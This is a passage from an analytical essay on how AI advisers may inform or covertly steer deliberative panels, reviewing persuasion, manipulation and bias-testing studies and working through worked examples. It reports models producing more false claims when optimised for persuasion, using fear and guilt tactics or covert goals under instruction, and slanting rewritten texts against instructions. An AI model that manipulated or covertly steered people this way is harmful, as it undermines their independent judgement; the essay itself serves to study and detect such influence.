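Larger experiments that gave the AI a fixed position to argue for did find persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

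At first sight this is good news for the information explanation, because the models changed minds by giving people information. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims rated as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other strategies and 62% when the model had instructions to use facts. The researchers also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

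| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (percentage points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. People in the most persuasive conditions heard more than three times as many true claims as the average participant, and about seven times as many false ones. The experiments measured opinions, not knowledge, so it is unclear whether these people came away knowing more.

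The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it said more false things but became no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true. If so, an adviser would keep most of its persuasive power even if an organiser removed every false claim from its answers. The selection of facts would also still be one-sided, since these models were told to argue for one position. An adviser told to inform would presumably do better on both counts, but many facts in its answers would not be evidence that it had.

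### Opinions and actions

Information also seems to affect what people think more than what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 percentage points over a neutral conversation, but strategies that did little to change people's opinions produced at least as many signatures. Across conditions, the effect on support had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing.

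A panel's ratings measure opinion. Even if the assisted panels rate the trial higher because they learned more, their members may be no more likely to campaign for it. A burst of campaigning among them also wouldn't be good evidence that they had learned more.

The same experiments show why an organiser can't rely on asking members how much they learned. In the conditions where participants reported learning most, the AI had also changed opinions most, with a correlation of about 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. This looks like the sign that those who learned most moved most, even though every model was trying to persuade. The participants' reports could not show whether what they had learned was true or whether they had heard the other side. A quiz can test both if its writer is independent of the adviser, mixes in false statements, as Luettgau and colleagues did, and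 includes the inconvenient facts for both sides.

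## Steering: how an adviser moves a conclusion, even with true statements

An assisted panel could get every answer right on a fair quiz and still have reached its conclusion partly because of the adviser's slant. Steering does not depend on the balance of good reasons, so one way to recognise it is to ask whether the adviser would have moved the panel just as far in the same direction if those reasons had favoured the other side.

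### Persuasion, error, flattery and manipulation

Rational persuasion would have moved the panel the other way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

An adviser's honest mistakes can mislead a panel badly, but they don't tend to favour one side. If the adviser gives the wrong figure for how long the particles stay in the air, its next mistake is as likely to favour the other side, and a correction should undo the damage. Mistakes that nearly all favour one side amount to steering, even if each one is honest.

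Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with whoever is using them. It strengthens the view each user already holds, so in a panel of supporters and opponents it would mostly spread the ratings out. The average would not move much unless most members started on the same side.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to separate from steering. Akbulut and colleagues, building on a taxonomy that El-Sayed and others published in 2024, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add secrecy and call manipulation "hidden influence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and might charm her, make her feel guilty, or exaggerate the advantages of the option he prefers. An adviser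 that did any of this to a panel would be steering it. But steering can also be open, since members may know that an adviser leans one way and follow it anyway.

### Steering without intent

Steering doesn't have to be deliberate either. Irving wants something, but whether an AI system wants anything is disputed. If the definition required intent, the organiser would have to settle that question, which nobody knows how to do. But the organiser can measure whether the system's output leans one way.

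Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to turn short texts that people had written on contested topics into social media posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored the opinion in each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Despite this instruction, the models slanted the texts, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because their training data overlap. If so, an organiser who used several models to guard against the slant of any one of them would be less protected than it seems.

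A model's stated opinion is not a reliable guide to its slant. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a favourable view when asked but made people's posts less favourable.

A small slant can also grow as people react to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI system into a standard model of opinion change, in which people hold to their starting views to some extent and otherwise adopt the views they hear. The AI moves every view it passes on part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$, so that a view $x$ comes across as

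$$f(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu.$$

If all members listen to one another equally and give a weight of $\lambda$ to their own starting views, the panel's average moves from $\bar{x}_0$ to

$$\bar{x}^* = \frac{\lambda\,\bar{x}_0 + (1-\lambda)(1-m)\,\nu}{1-(1-\lambda)\,m}.$$

Suppose a geoengineering panel starts with an average view of 50, members give their starting views a weight of 0.2, and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards 80 ($m = 0.9$). The AI shifts the first messages by an average of 3 points. The panel's average eventually rises by almost 9, because members absorb the slanted views and repeat them, and the AI slants them again. This example assumes that every message passes through the AI, so it would overstate the effect of an adviser that only answers questions.

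### The prosecutor's test

An adviser can also move a conclusion by choosing which true things to report, and this works even on someone who reasons perfectly. It may be harder to notice than slanted wording. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

A judge must convict or acquit each defendant. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect test she convicts the guilty 30%.

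The prosecutor can do better with a worse test. Suppose it flags every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, and the prosecutor reports every result honestly. Of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. If a test flags a fraction $q$ of innocent people, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q},$$

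which is exactly 50% when $q = 3/7$. The judge therefore convicts all 60.

Everything the judge has been told is true, and she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. On the evidence she has, acquitting them all would be no better. The bias comes from the choice of test. The 30 extra convictions count as steering because those defendants are innocent and the test moved her towards convicting them.

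The result depends on several assumptions. The judge and the prosecutor start from the same 30%. The prosecutor commits to the test before seeing any results and cannot hide them afterwards. The judge knows how often the test flags innocent people and updates her beliefs correctly. Her decision is all or nothing. In 60 of 100 cases she ends up 50% sure of guilt, and in the other 40 she is certain of innocence, so her average belief is still 30%. No test she understands could change that average. If she set fines in proportion to the probability of guilt, the prosecutor would gain nothing by choosing one test over another. A panel's yes-or-no vote is therefore easier to steer this way than an average rating, provided members know the adviser's rule.

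If the judge does not know the rule, the results change a good deal:

| Share of innocent people the test flags | Share the judge believes it flags | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 | 0 |
| 3 in 7 | 3 in 7 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 in 7 | 4 in 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 in 7 | None | 70 | 40 |
| All | None | 100 | 70 |
| None | All | 0 | 0 |

A judge who knows the prosecutor's rule for flagging people limits how far the prosecutor can slant it, because a prosecutor who flags 4 in 7 innocent people loses every conviction. There is no such limit if the judge takes each flag at face value. But a judge can also be too suspicious. In the last row, the judge ignores a perfect test and acquits 30 guilty people.

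Panels with an AI adviser are usually in the position of the uninformed judge. A model with fixed instructions applies roughly the same rule with every panel, so the commitment assumption may hold better for it than for a human advocate. But the members don't know the rule, and the developer may not either. Publishing the instructions helps. The social network X released the implementation of a feature that uses its model Grok to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it on posts about abortion, found that the explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and traced the difference to a single guideline.

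The geoengineering panels could have the same problem. Suppose members begin with ten worries about the trial. They think each has a 30% chance of being groundless, and they drop a worry once that chance reaches 50%. Each dropped worry raises support by 2 points. For all three groundless worries, and for three of the seven real ones, the adviser correctly reports that a study found no sign of the problem. The members drop all six, and support rises by 12 points. If the adviser had led them to drop only the three groundless worries, support would have risen by 6. In the earlier sum, information and steering therefore contribute 6 points each, leaving 2 points of the gap for noise or for error on the unassisted side.

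### A facilitator that repeats what people propose

A selection rule can steer a conclusion even when nobody intends to argue for one side. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real donations among charities. Each text discussion lasted five minutes. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

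Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the median group already had the highest possible score, so there was little room for improvement. However, the groups divided the money differently with a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the other. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators often restated a split that one member had proposed, which made an unusual proposal seem like a natural starting point. A restatement could have this effect even if it was accurate.

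The finding needs some caution because the researchers' analysis of shifts in individual charities was exploratory, and they hadn't chosen the sample size for it. It is also a borderline case of steering, because an AI that amplifies unusual proposals will push in whatever direction those proposals point. Still, the shift resulted from how the AI ran the discussion, not from anything new about the charity.

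The participants preferred rounds with a facilitator, and many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive. Yet speaking turns were about as unequal as in rounds without one, and people took slightly fewer of them. Parisi and colleagues write that participants trusted the process more under the conditions where the facilitators had influence, but their evidence does not fully support this because the survey did not ask about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and people felt very slightly more heard without one. Participants did still prefer the facilitated rounds, so an organiser can't detect steering by asking members whether they liked the adviser.

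### Do people respond to the reasons?

A study from the University of Kent and the University of Oxford suggests that people often follow advice even when it comes without good reasons, which makes steering easier. The study, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after learning that it would sell for $300 online.

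In the first of three experiments, some people read advice to act selfishly and others read advice to act generously. The two groups' answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher made no detectable difference, though people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. In the second experiment, a chatbot first gave either useful or ridiculous answers to people's own questions. One ridiculous answer recommended daily interpretive dance as a remedy for lazy teammates. People noticed the difference in quality, but it did not change how much the chatbot's later advice influenced them.

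The third experiment gave all 663 participants a recommendation to choose the selfish option, but varied the reasons. Some participants got sensible reasons, others got a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation with only the restatement moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Sensible reasons did not work significantly better than the restatement. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

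That conclusion may be a little strong. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, so reasons could have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The reasons were also fairly obvious, so someone who reads only a recommendation to take the higher price can easily supply them. In the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Panel members also have to defend their views to one another, which might make them examine advice more closely than someone answering a survey alone.

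Searching the transcripts for manipulative language wouldn't reliably reveal steering either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. In finance and health, however, the instruction to manipulate made the model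 more effective on some measures.

### Covert and open persuasion

Nearly all of these experiments presented people with a persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

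The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's position moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

The main obstacle was that the covert version had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic topics, 40% of the people with this version never had a conversation that mentioned it. This doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. But the subject also came up just a few times for those people, usually in passing.

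Members of a deliberative panel discuss the subject all weekend, so a side experiment on the same platform is a closer comparison. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

If individual ratings of field trials have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier calculation of noise, these effects translate as follows:

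| What the chatbot did | Standard deviations | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly when the subject came up, for eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.9 |
| Gave a slanted account of an assigned subject | 0.168 | 4.2 |
| Argued openly against the person's view, once | 0.36 | 9.0 |

The gap of 14 points would be 0.56 standard deviations, larger than any of these. Some of the 9 points may also be rational persuasion, since an open argument can contain good reasons. Steering alone is therefore somewhat unlikely to have produced the gap. However, a weekend with an adviser offers far more exposure than one conversation, and members can pass a slant on to one another.

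### Testing the Habermas Machine for bias

The developers of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements of a group's common ground, have made the most direct attempt to rule out steering in group deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. This could be because the groups found similar reasons persuasive or because the machine pushed them all the same way.

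To test whether the machine's bias was moving people, the researchers used a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question they drew a line through this space from "disagree" to "agree", and placed each member's written opinion and each of the machine's statements on it. They then calculated what fraction of the statements a group saw were on the "agree" side of its median opinion. If the bias was moving people, groups with a higher fraction should have had more members shift towards agreement.

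The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.152. Tessler and colleagues took this as evidence against bias as the cause. But the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.26, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly important one. At the top of the interval, a biased machine that put three quarters of its statements on the "agree" side instead of half would move an extra 6 or 7% of members, about half the size of the shift on asylum.

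Measurement error further weakens the test. The position scores of members' opinions correlated at only 0.64 with their stated positions, and random error in a predictor usually pulls the estimated slope towards zero.

A more basic limitation is that the test relies on differences between groups. If the machine gave every group's statements on asylum the same slight slant, groups discussing asylum would not differ in how much bias they saw, leaving almost nothing to correlate with their changes of opinion. The test could therefore miss a slant that moved all the groups' opinions in the same direction.

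The machine could also influence a group in ways that a scale from "agree" to "disagree" does not capture. A statement might match the median opinion exactly but mention costs before rights, or leave out an objection that would have started an argument. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a critique by Palomo Hernández, who argues that the system's optimisation target, training data and method of combining preferences all reflect a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The developers trained the machine to produce statements that people would endorse, so it may push groups towards agreement whichever side they end up on, and a test for a lean towards yes or no would miss this.

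Two other results support the developers. People who read one another's opinions without mediation did not become less divided. And in an exploratory analysis, groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. These results suggest that mediation brings people together whether a human or a machine does it. They are weaker evidence about why separate groups moved in the same direction.

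In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, partly because a good compromise may frame the issue in a new way rather than fall between the original opinions. They also accept that errors in the model could subtly bias its statements. To detect a slant common to all groups, researchers would have to vary the slant deliberately, for instance by giving similar groups mediators that lean in opposite directions.

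## Using human deliberation as the yardstick for AI influence

An organiser can also judge an AI adviser by comparing its influence with a kind of influence people already accept. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using the deliberative poll for this comparison.

Human deliberation is an attractive yardstick because nobody has to settle the right answer first. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax will not agree on which way an AI should move opinion about it, but they may well agree that balanced briefings, questions to experts and discussion with people who disagree are a fair way to move it.

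### How DeliberationBench works

The benchmark starts from four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from these polls and listed them in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*. Of these, 29 are about American policy, such as a wealth tax or a national holiday for federal elections, and 36 are about chatbots, such as making them as human-like as possible.

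The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each of them one of twelve topics. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, exchanged a few messages with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed their topic. The rest talked about travel, which showed how much opinions change when people just chat with an AI and answer the same questions twice. In the topic conversations, the researchers told the models only not to reveal their name or company. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, compared with a weekend for a typical deliberative poll.

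Finally, for each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in the experiment with the average change in the original poll.

### What the conversations changed

The more support a proposal had gained in the polls, the more it tended to gain in the AI conversations. This was true of both sets of questions:

| | American policy | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change after discussing the topic (0–10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
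| Association with the polls, topic conversations | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with the polls, travel conversations | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

The control group showed no association, which suggests that discussing the topic was what mattered. However, the control group was only a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

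The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for testing twelve topics. With about 43 people for each model on each topic, the study could have missed moderate differences. Kroner Dale and colleagues, the same three researchers writing for a general audience, call the similarity encouraging. It is only mildly encouraging, because models with a common slant would also have similar effects, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly lean the same way.

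The AI conversations did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarization. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03). The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. This rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the conversations failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart.

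Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible but say their analysis doesn't confirm it. A simpler possible explanation is that participants in the experiment never encountered each other's views. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people read statements that drew on their whole group's opinions, and Tessler and colleagues report that those groups ended up less divided. The missing effect may therefore be due to the one-to-one format, in which case it is weak evidence about advisers that work with a whole panel.

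### The argument from resemblance

The case for the benchmark is that deliberative polls change minds mainly for good reasons, so if conversations with an AI change opinions in a similar pattern, they probably do so for similar reasons. If the pattern diverges, the AI may be changing opinions by worse means.

Kroner Dale and colleagues would worry about a correlation near zero or negative, but they don't consider a perfect correlation ideal and don't want developers to train models to achieve one.

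This restraint is sensible, because a correlation doesn't measure how far the AI moves people. The correlation would be the same if the AI moved opinion three times as far as the poll did on every proposal, or if it added a point of support to every proposal regardless of merit.

With a single question, as in the geoengineering example, only the direction and size of the change can be compared. Suppose average support was 45 before the event. The unassisted panels rose by 5 points and the assisted panels by 19, so both moved the same way. If average support was 55 instead, the unassisted panels fell by 5 while the assisted panels rose by 9, and the adviser fails the test. The final gap is 14 points in both cases, so an organiser who uses this yardstick has to survey the panels beforehand. An adviser that passes on direction alone may still have moved opinion much further than unassisted deliberation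 did.

### Do deliberative polls change minds for good reasons?

Some evidence suggests that deliberation changes opinions in the ways its theorists approve of. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes an Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic, in which participants learned a lot and the learning drove the change in opinion. *Change for the better* tests the claim and reports substantial but qualified support for it.

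Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, had less success finding the reasons. The poll brought together 348 people from across the European Union for three days in 2009. Compared with a control group, they became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European. Sanders considered whether the participants were unusual, had learned more, had high-quality discussions, had conformed to their group, or had been swayed by other people at the event. None of these explanations was satisfactory. The participants may still have had good reasons, since Sanders had to rely on survey answers to reconstruct three days of reading and conversation, but we can't assume that they did.

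The quality of the discussion may matter as well as its direction. In the event with 38 American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues found that opinion followed the balance of the discussion more closely in rooms where speakers justified their points better. Whether the points were new made no detectable difference. These results moderately support using human deliberation as the yardstick. However, the study measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade people without being a good reason.

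Even participants who reason perfectly depend on what the organisers give them to read. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". If a briefing omits an important objection, an AI that raises it will appear to be at fault for the resulting divergence.

The polls are noisy too, and opinions in another sample might have shifted differently. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this noise weakens the measured association. A poor match could therefore come from an unreliable yardstick instead of a bad influence. Software also moderated the 2023 poll on chatbots. According to Goyal and colleagues, it managed a queue of speakers and limited each turn to 45 seconds. This is very different from giving advice, but it makes "human deliberation" a slightly imprecise description.

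### Does a similar shift have a similar cause?

Two very different processes can produce the same set of opinions. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a group whose views converge. Everyone may have moved towards the average, which looks like conformity, or some sceptics and some supporters may have switched sides, which looks more like reconsideration. A comparison of averages, such as the one in DeliberationBench, cannot distinguish these processes.

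A discussion's quality is not a reliable guide to the process behind it either. *Can LLMs deliberate?* compared discussions among language models with those among people. The models could produce high-quality deliberation, but they expressed far fewer distinct perspectives, and their views diverged whereas human views converged.

A more specific worry is that AI models and deliberative polls may lean the same way. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) examined 65 survey statements (not the 65 in DeliberationBench) on which earlier deliberative polls had significantly changed opinion. Participants tended to move in cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist directions. The researchers had suggested beforehand that a format built on equality and the common good might prime people to favour policies that reflect those values. If AI models lean in those directions too,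 their influence will match the polls' results whether or not they give anyone a good reason to change their mind.

These shifts may also have an innocent explanation. The strongest were on factual statements, so participants may have learned things that happened to favour one side. Gastil and colleagues also had only the statements on which opinion had changed significantly, so they could not tell how often deliberation leaves opinion unchanged. Still, their result makes a match with unassisted deliberation less informative.

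A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an adviser informs people or steers them. An informing adviser would move opinion in the same direction as the poll on 80% of questions. A steering adviser that shares the poll's lean would do so on 60%. After a match on one question, the odds that the adviser informs people rise only from 1 to 1 to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.6} = 1.33 \text{ to } 1,$$

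or from 50% to about 57%. After a mismatch, they fall to $0.2/0.4$, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. On these invented figures, a mismatch tells the observer more than a match, which supports the researchers' decision to treat the benchmark mainly as an alarm. Matches on many questions would add up to stronger evidence, but less than their number suggests if one lean lies behind them all.

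### When a mismatch is a false alarm

The AI may also have done better than the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI could give people information that moves their views in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, and that penalising the model would then be wrong. They recommend looking into large differences one by one.

Outdated polls can produce the same problem. The researchers left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the questions they did use to need new polls soon. An adviser with current information might diverge from an old poll simply because of what has happened since. All the data come from Americans, so the benchmark cannot show how deliberation would move people elsewhere.

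Both sets of geoengineering panels meet at the same time with the same booklet, so the yardstick is not out of date. The adviser may still have done better, however. If it corrected a mistake in the booklet, the assisted panels would diverge from the unassisted ones because the assisted panels were right.

Divergences that would materially benefit the company that makes the model deserve suspicion from the start, and Hewitt and colleagues single these out. Several of their questions could reveal such a divergence, including whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. If talking to a company's chatbot made people more accepting of this practice, while deliberation made them less accepting, the company should not get the benefit of the doubt.

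### What the absence of a gap shows

The lack of a divergence is not proof that the AI's influence was harmless, even if a divergence is a warning. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) come close to treating it as proof in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 Americans discuss one of three policies in groups of three: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting the police use live facial recognition.

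Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them examine their own view. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers told the chatbot not to argue for or against the policy. They measured the average size of the change in people's opinions on a seven-point scale, ignoring its direction:

| Before the discussion | Change before the discussion | Change from start to finish |
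|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The totals did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that this suggests the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants".

The totals can support only the part about over-influence, not the part about steering, because they measure the size of changes but not their direction. Suppose everyone on the geoengineering panels starts at 50. On the assisted panels, every member moves up by 14 points. On the unassisted panels, half move up by 14 and half move down by 14. The average size of the change is 14 in both conditions, but the assisted panels finish at an average of 64 and the unassisted panels at an average of 50.

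Li and colleagues also found that the direction of change did not differ between the conditions, which is better evidence. On average, participants moved against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting. The lack of a difference between conditions makes a large slant unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one, since it had only about 130 people for each policy in each condition.

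People who had used the chatbot changed more before the discussion than those who had watched the video, and less during it (0.55 points compared with 0.70). Li and colleagues think that the chatbot brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway. But it might have replaced some of the influence that members would have had on one another. People would then finish equally far from where they began, but more of the change would be due to the chatbot.

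One conversation shows how hard it is to tell whether the chatbot changed a participant's view. A participant who mildly supported the Medicaid requirement said that people who want assistance should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The question was fair but also contained an argument against the policy. The participant found the logic "somewhat circular" and ended up neutral. A similar participant who had reflected alone moved even further against the policy, so the question may have made no difference.

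The result also applies to a chatbot built to be neutral, and Li and colleagues stress that ordinary commercial models are different. In their ethics statement, they add that even a carefully designed system could subtly steer public opinion.

An organiser who compared only the average change in opinion, which was equal after the chatbot and the video, would have missed two effects of the chatbot. Groups that had used it scored higher on an index of discussion quality, which includes how well people justify their claims and whether they look for compromises. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. A language model did the scoring, though its total scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The gap between the members who had started the discussion furthest apart also shrank more, by 0.56 points after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video.

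## Separating differences of fact from differences of value

Two panels can disagree because they expect different things to happen or because they care differently about the same things. If the assisted panels expect less harm from a field trial than the unassisted panels do, they disagree about a fact that evidence could in principle settle. If both expect the same harm but one minds it more, they disagree about values, and measurement alone will not resolve the disagreement. The averages of 64 and 50 don't show which kind of disagreement this is. Psychologists developed a method for separating the two, best known for its use in a dispute about police bullets.

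### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they did too little to stop a wounded person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts for support.

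Dhami and Mumpower (2018) explain in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, they confused what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet physically does. Policy makers were making judgments about ballistics that they were not qualified to make, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments poorly.

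In a study published in 1976, the psychologists Hammond and Adelman divided the work between policy makers and ballistics experts. They learned from the policy makers which effects mattered: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. Hammond and Adelman gave the three effects equal weight, combined the weights with the ratings, and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to seriously injure them or harm bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

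Weighting the three effects equally was a value judgement, but it did not affect the comparison with the old bullet. The new bullet was better on all three, so anyone who wanted more stopping effectiveness and fewer injuries had reason to prefer it. The geoengineering panels have no option that is better on every count. Compared with no trial, a field trial offers a benefit and carries a risk, so the answer can depend on the weights.

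Adelman later concluded from the case that, as a general rule, policy makers should be responsible for value judgements and technical experts for factual ones. An AI adviser that followed this rule would estimate the effects of a trial and leave the members to decide how much each effect matters.

### Splitting the 14 points

To apply the method to the panels, suppose that each member's rating follows a simple rule:

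$$\text{support} = 50 + (\text{benefit weight} \times \text{believed benefit}) - (\text{risk weight} \times \text{believed risk}).$$

The believed benefit and risk run from 0 (none at all) to 100. A value weight is how much a consideration counts in someone's overall judgement. The panels' averages are:

| | Believed benefit | Believed risk | Benefit weight | Risk weight | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
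| Without the adviser | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 + 25 − 25 = 50 |
| With the adviser | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 50 + 36 − 22 = 64 |

Economists use a technique called the Oaxaca–Blinder method to explain gaps between the averages of two groups, such as the wages of men and women. Here, the analyst starts with the unassisted panels and changes only their beliefs to those of the assisted panels. Support rises by

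$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10.$$

The analyst then goes back to the unassisted panels and changes only their weights:

$$0.1 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 50 = 2.5.$$

These two effects add up to 12.5 points. The other 1.5 come from the interaction between beliefs and weights ($0.1 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 10$). The assisted members expect more benefit and also give each unit of benefit more weight, so the two changes together have a larger effect than their separate effects combined.

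There is no correct way to assign the 1.5 points. An analyst who changes the weights first and then the beliefs will credit beliefs with 11.5 points, and one who does the reverse will credit weights with 4. The order hardly matters here because beliefs account for most of the gap either way. If the interaction were large, the order could determine whether beliefs or weights appear to account for most of the gap.

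The 2.5 points for weights are also a net figure. The higher benefit weight raised support by 5 points, and the higher risk weight lowered it by 2.5. If the adviser had steered people crudely, by persuading them not to care about the risks, the risk weight would have fallen instead of rising.

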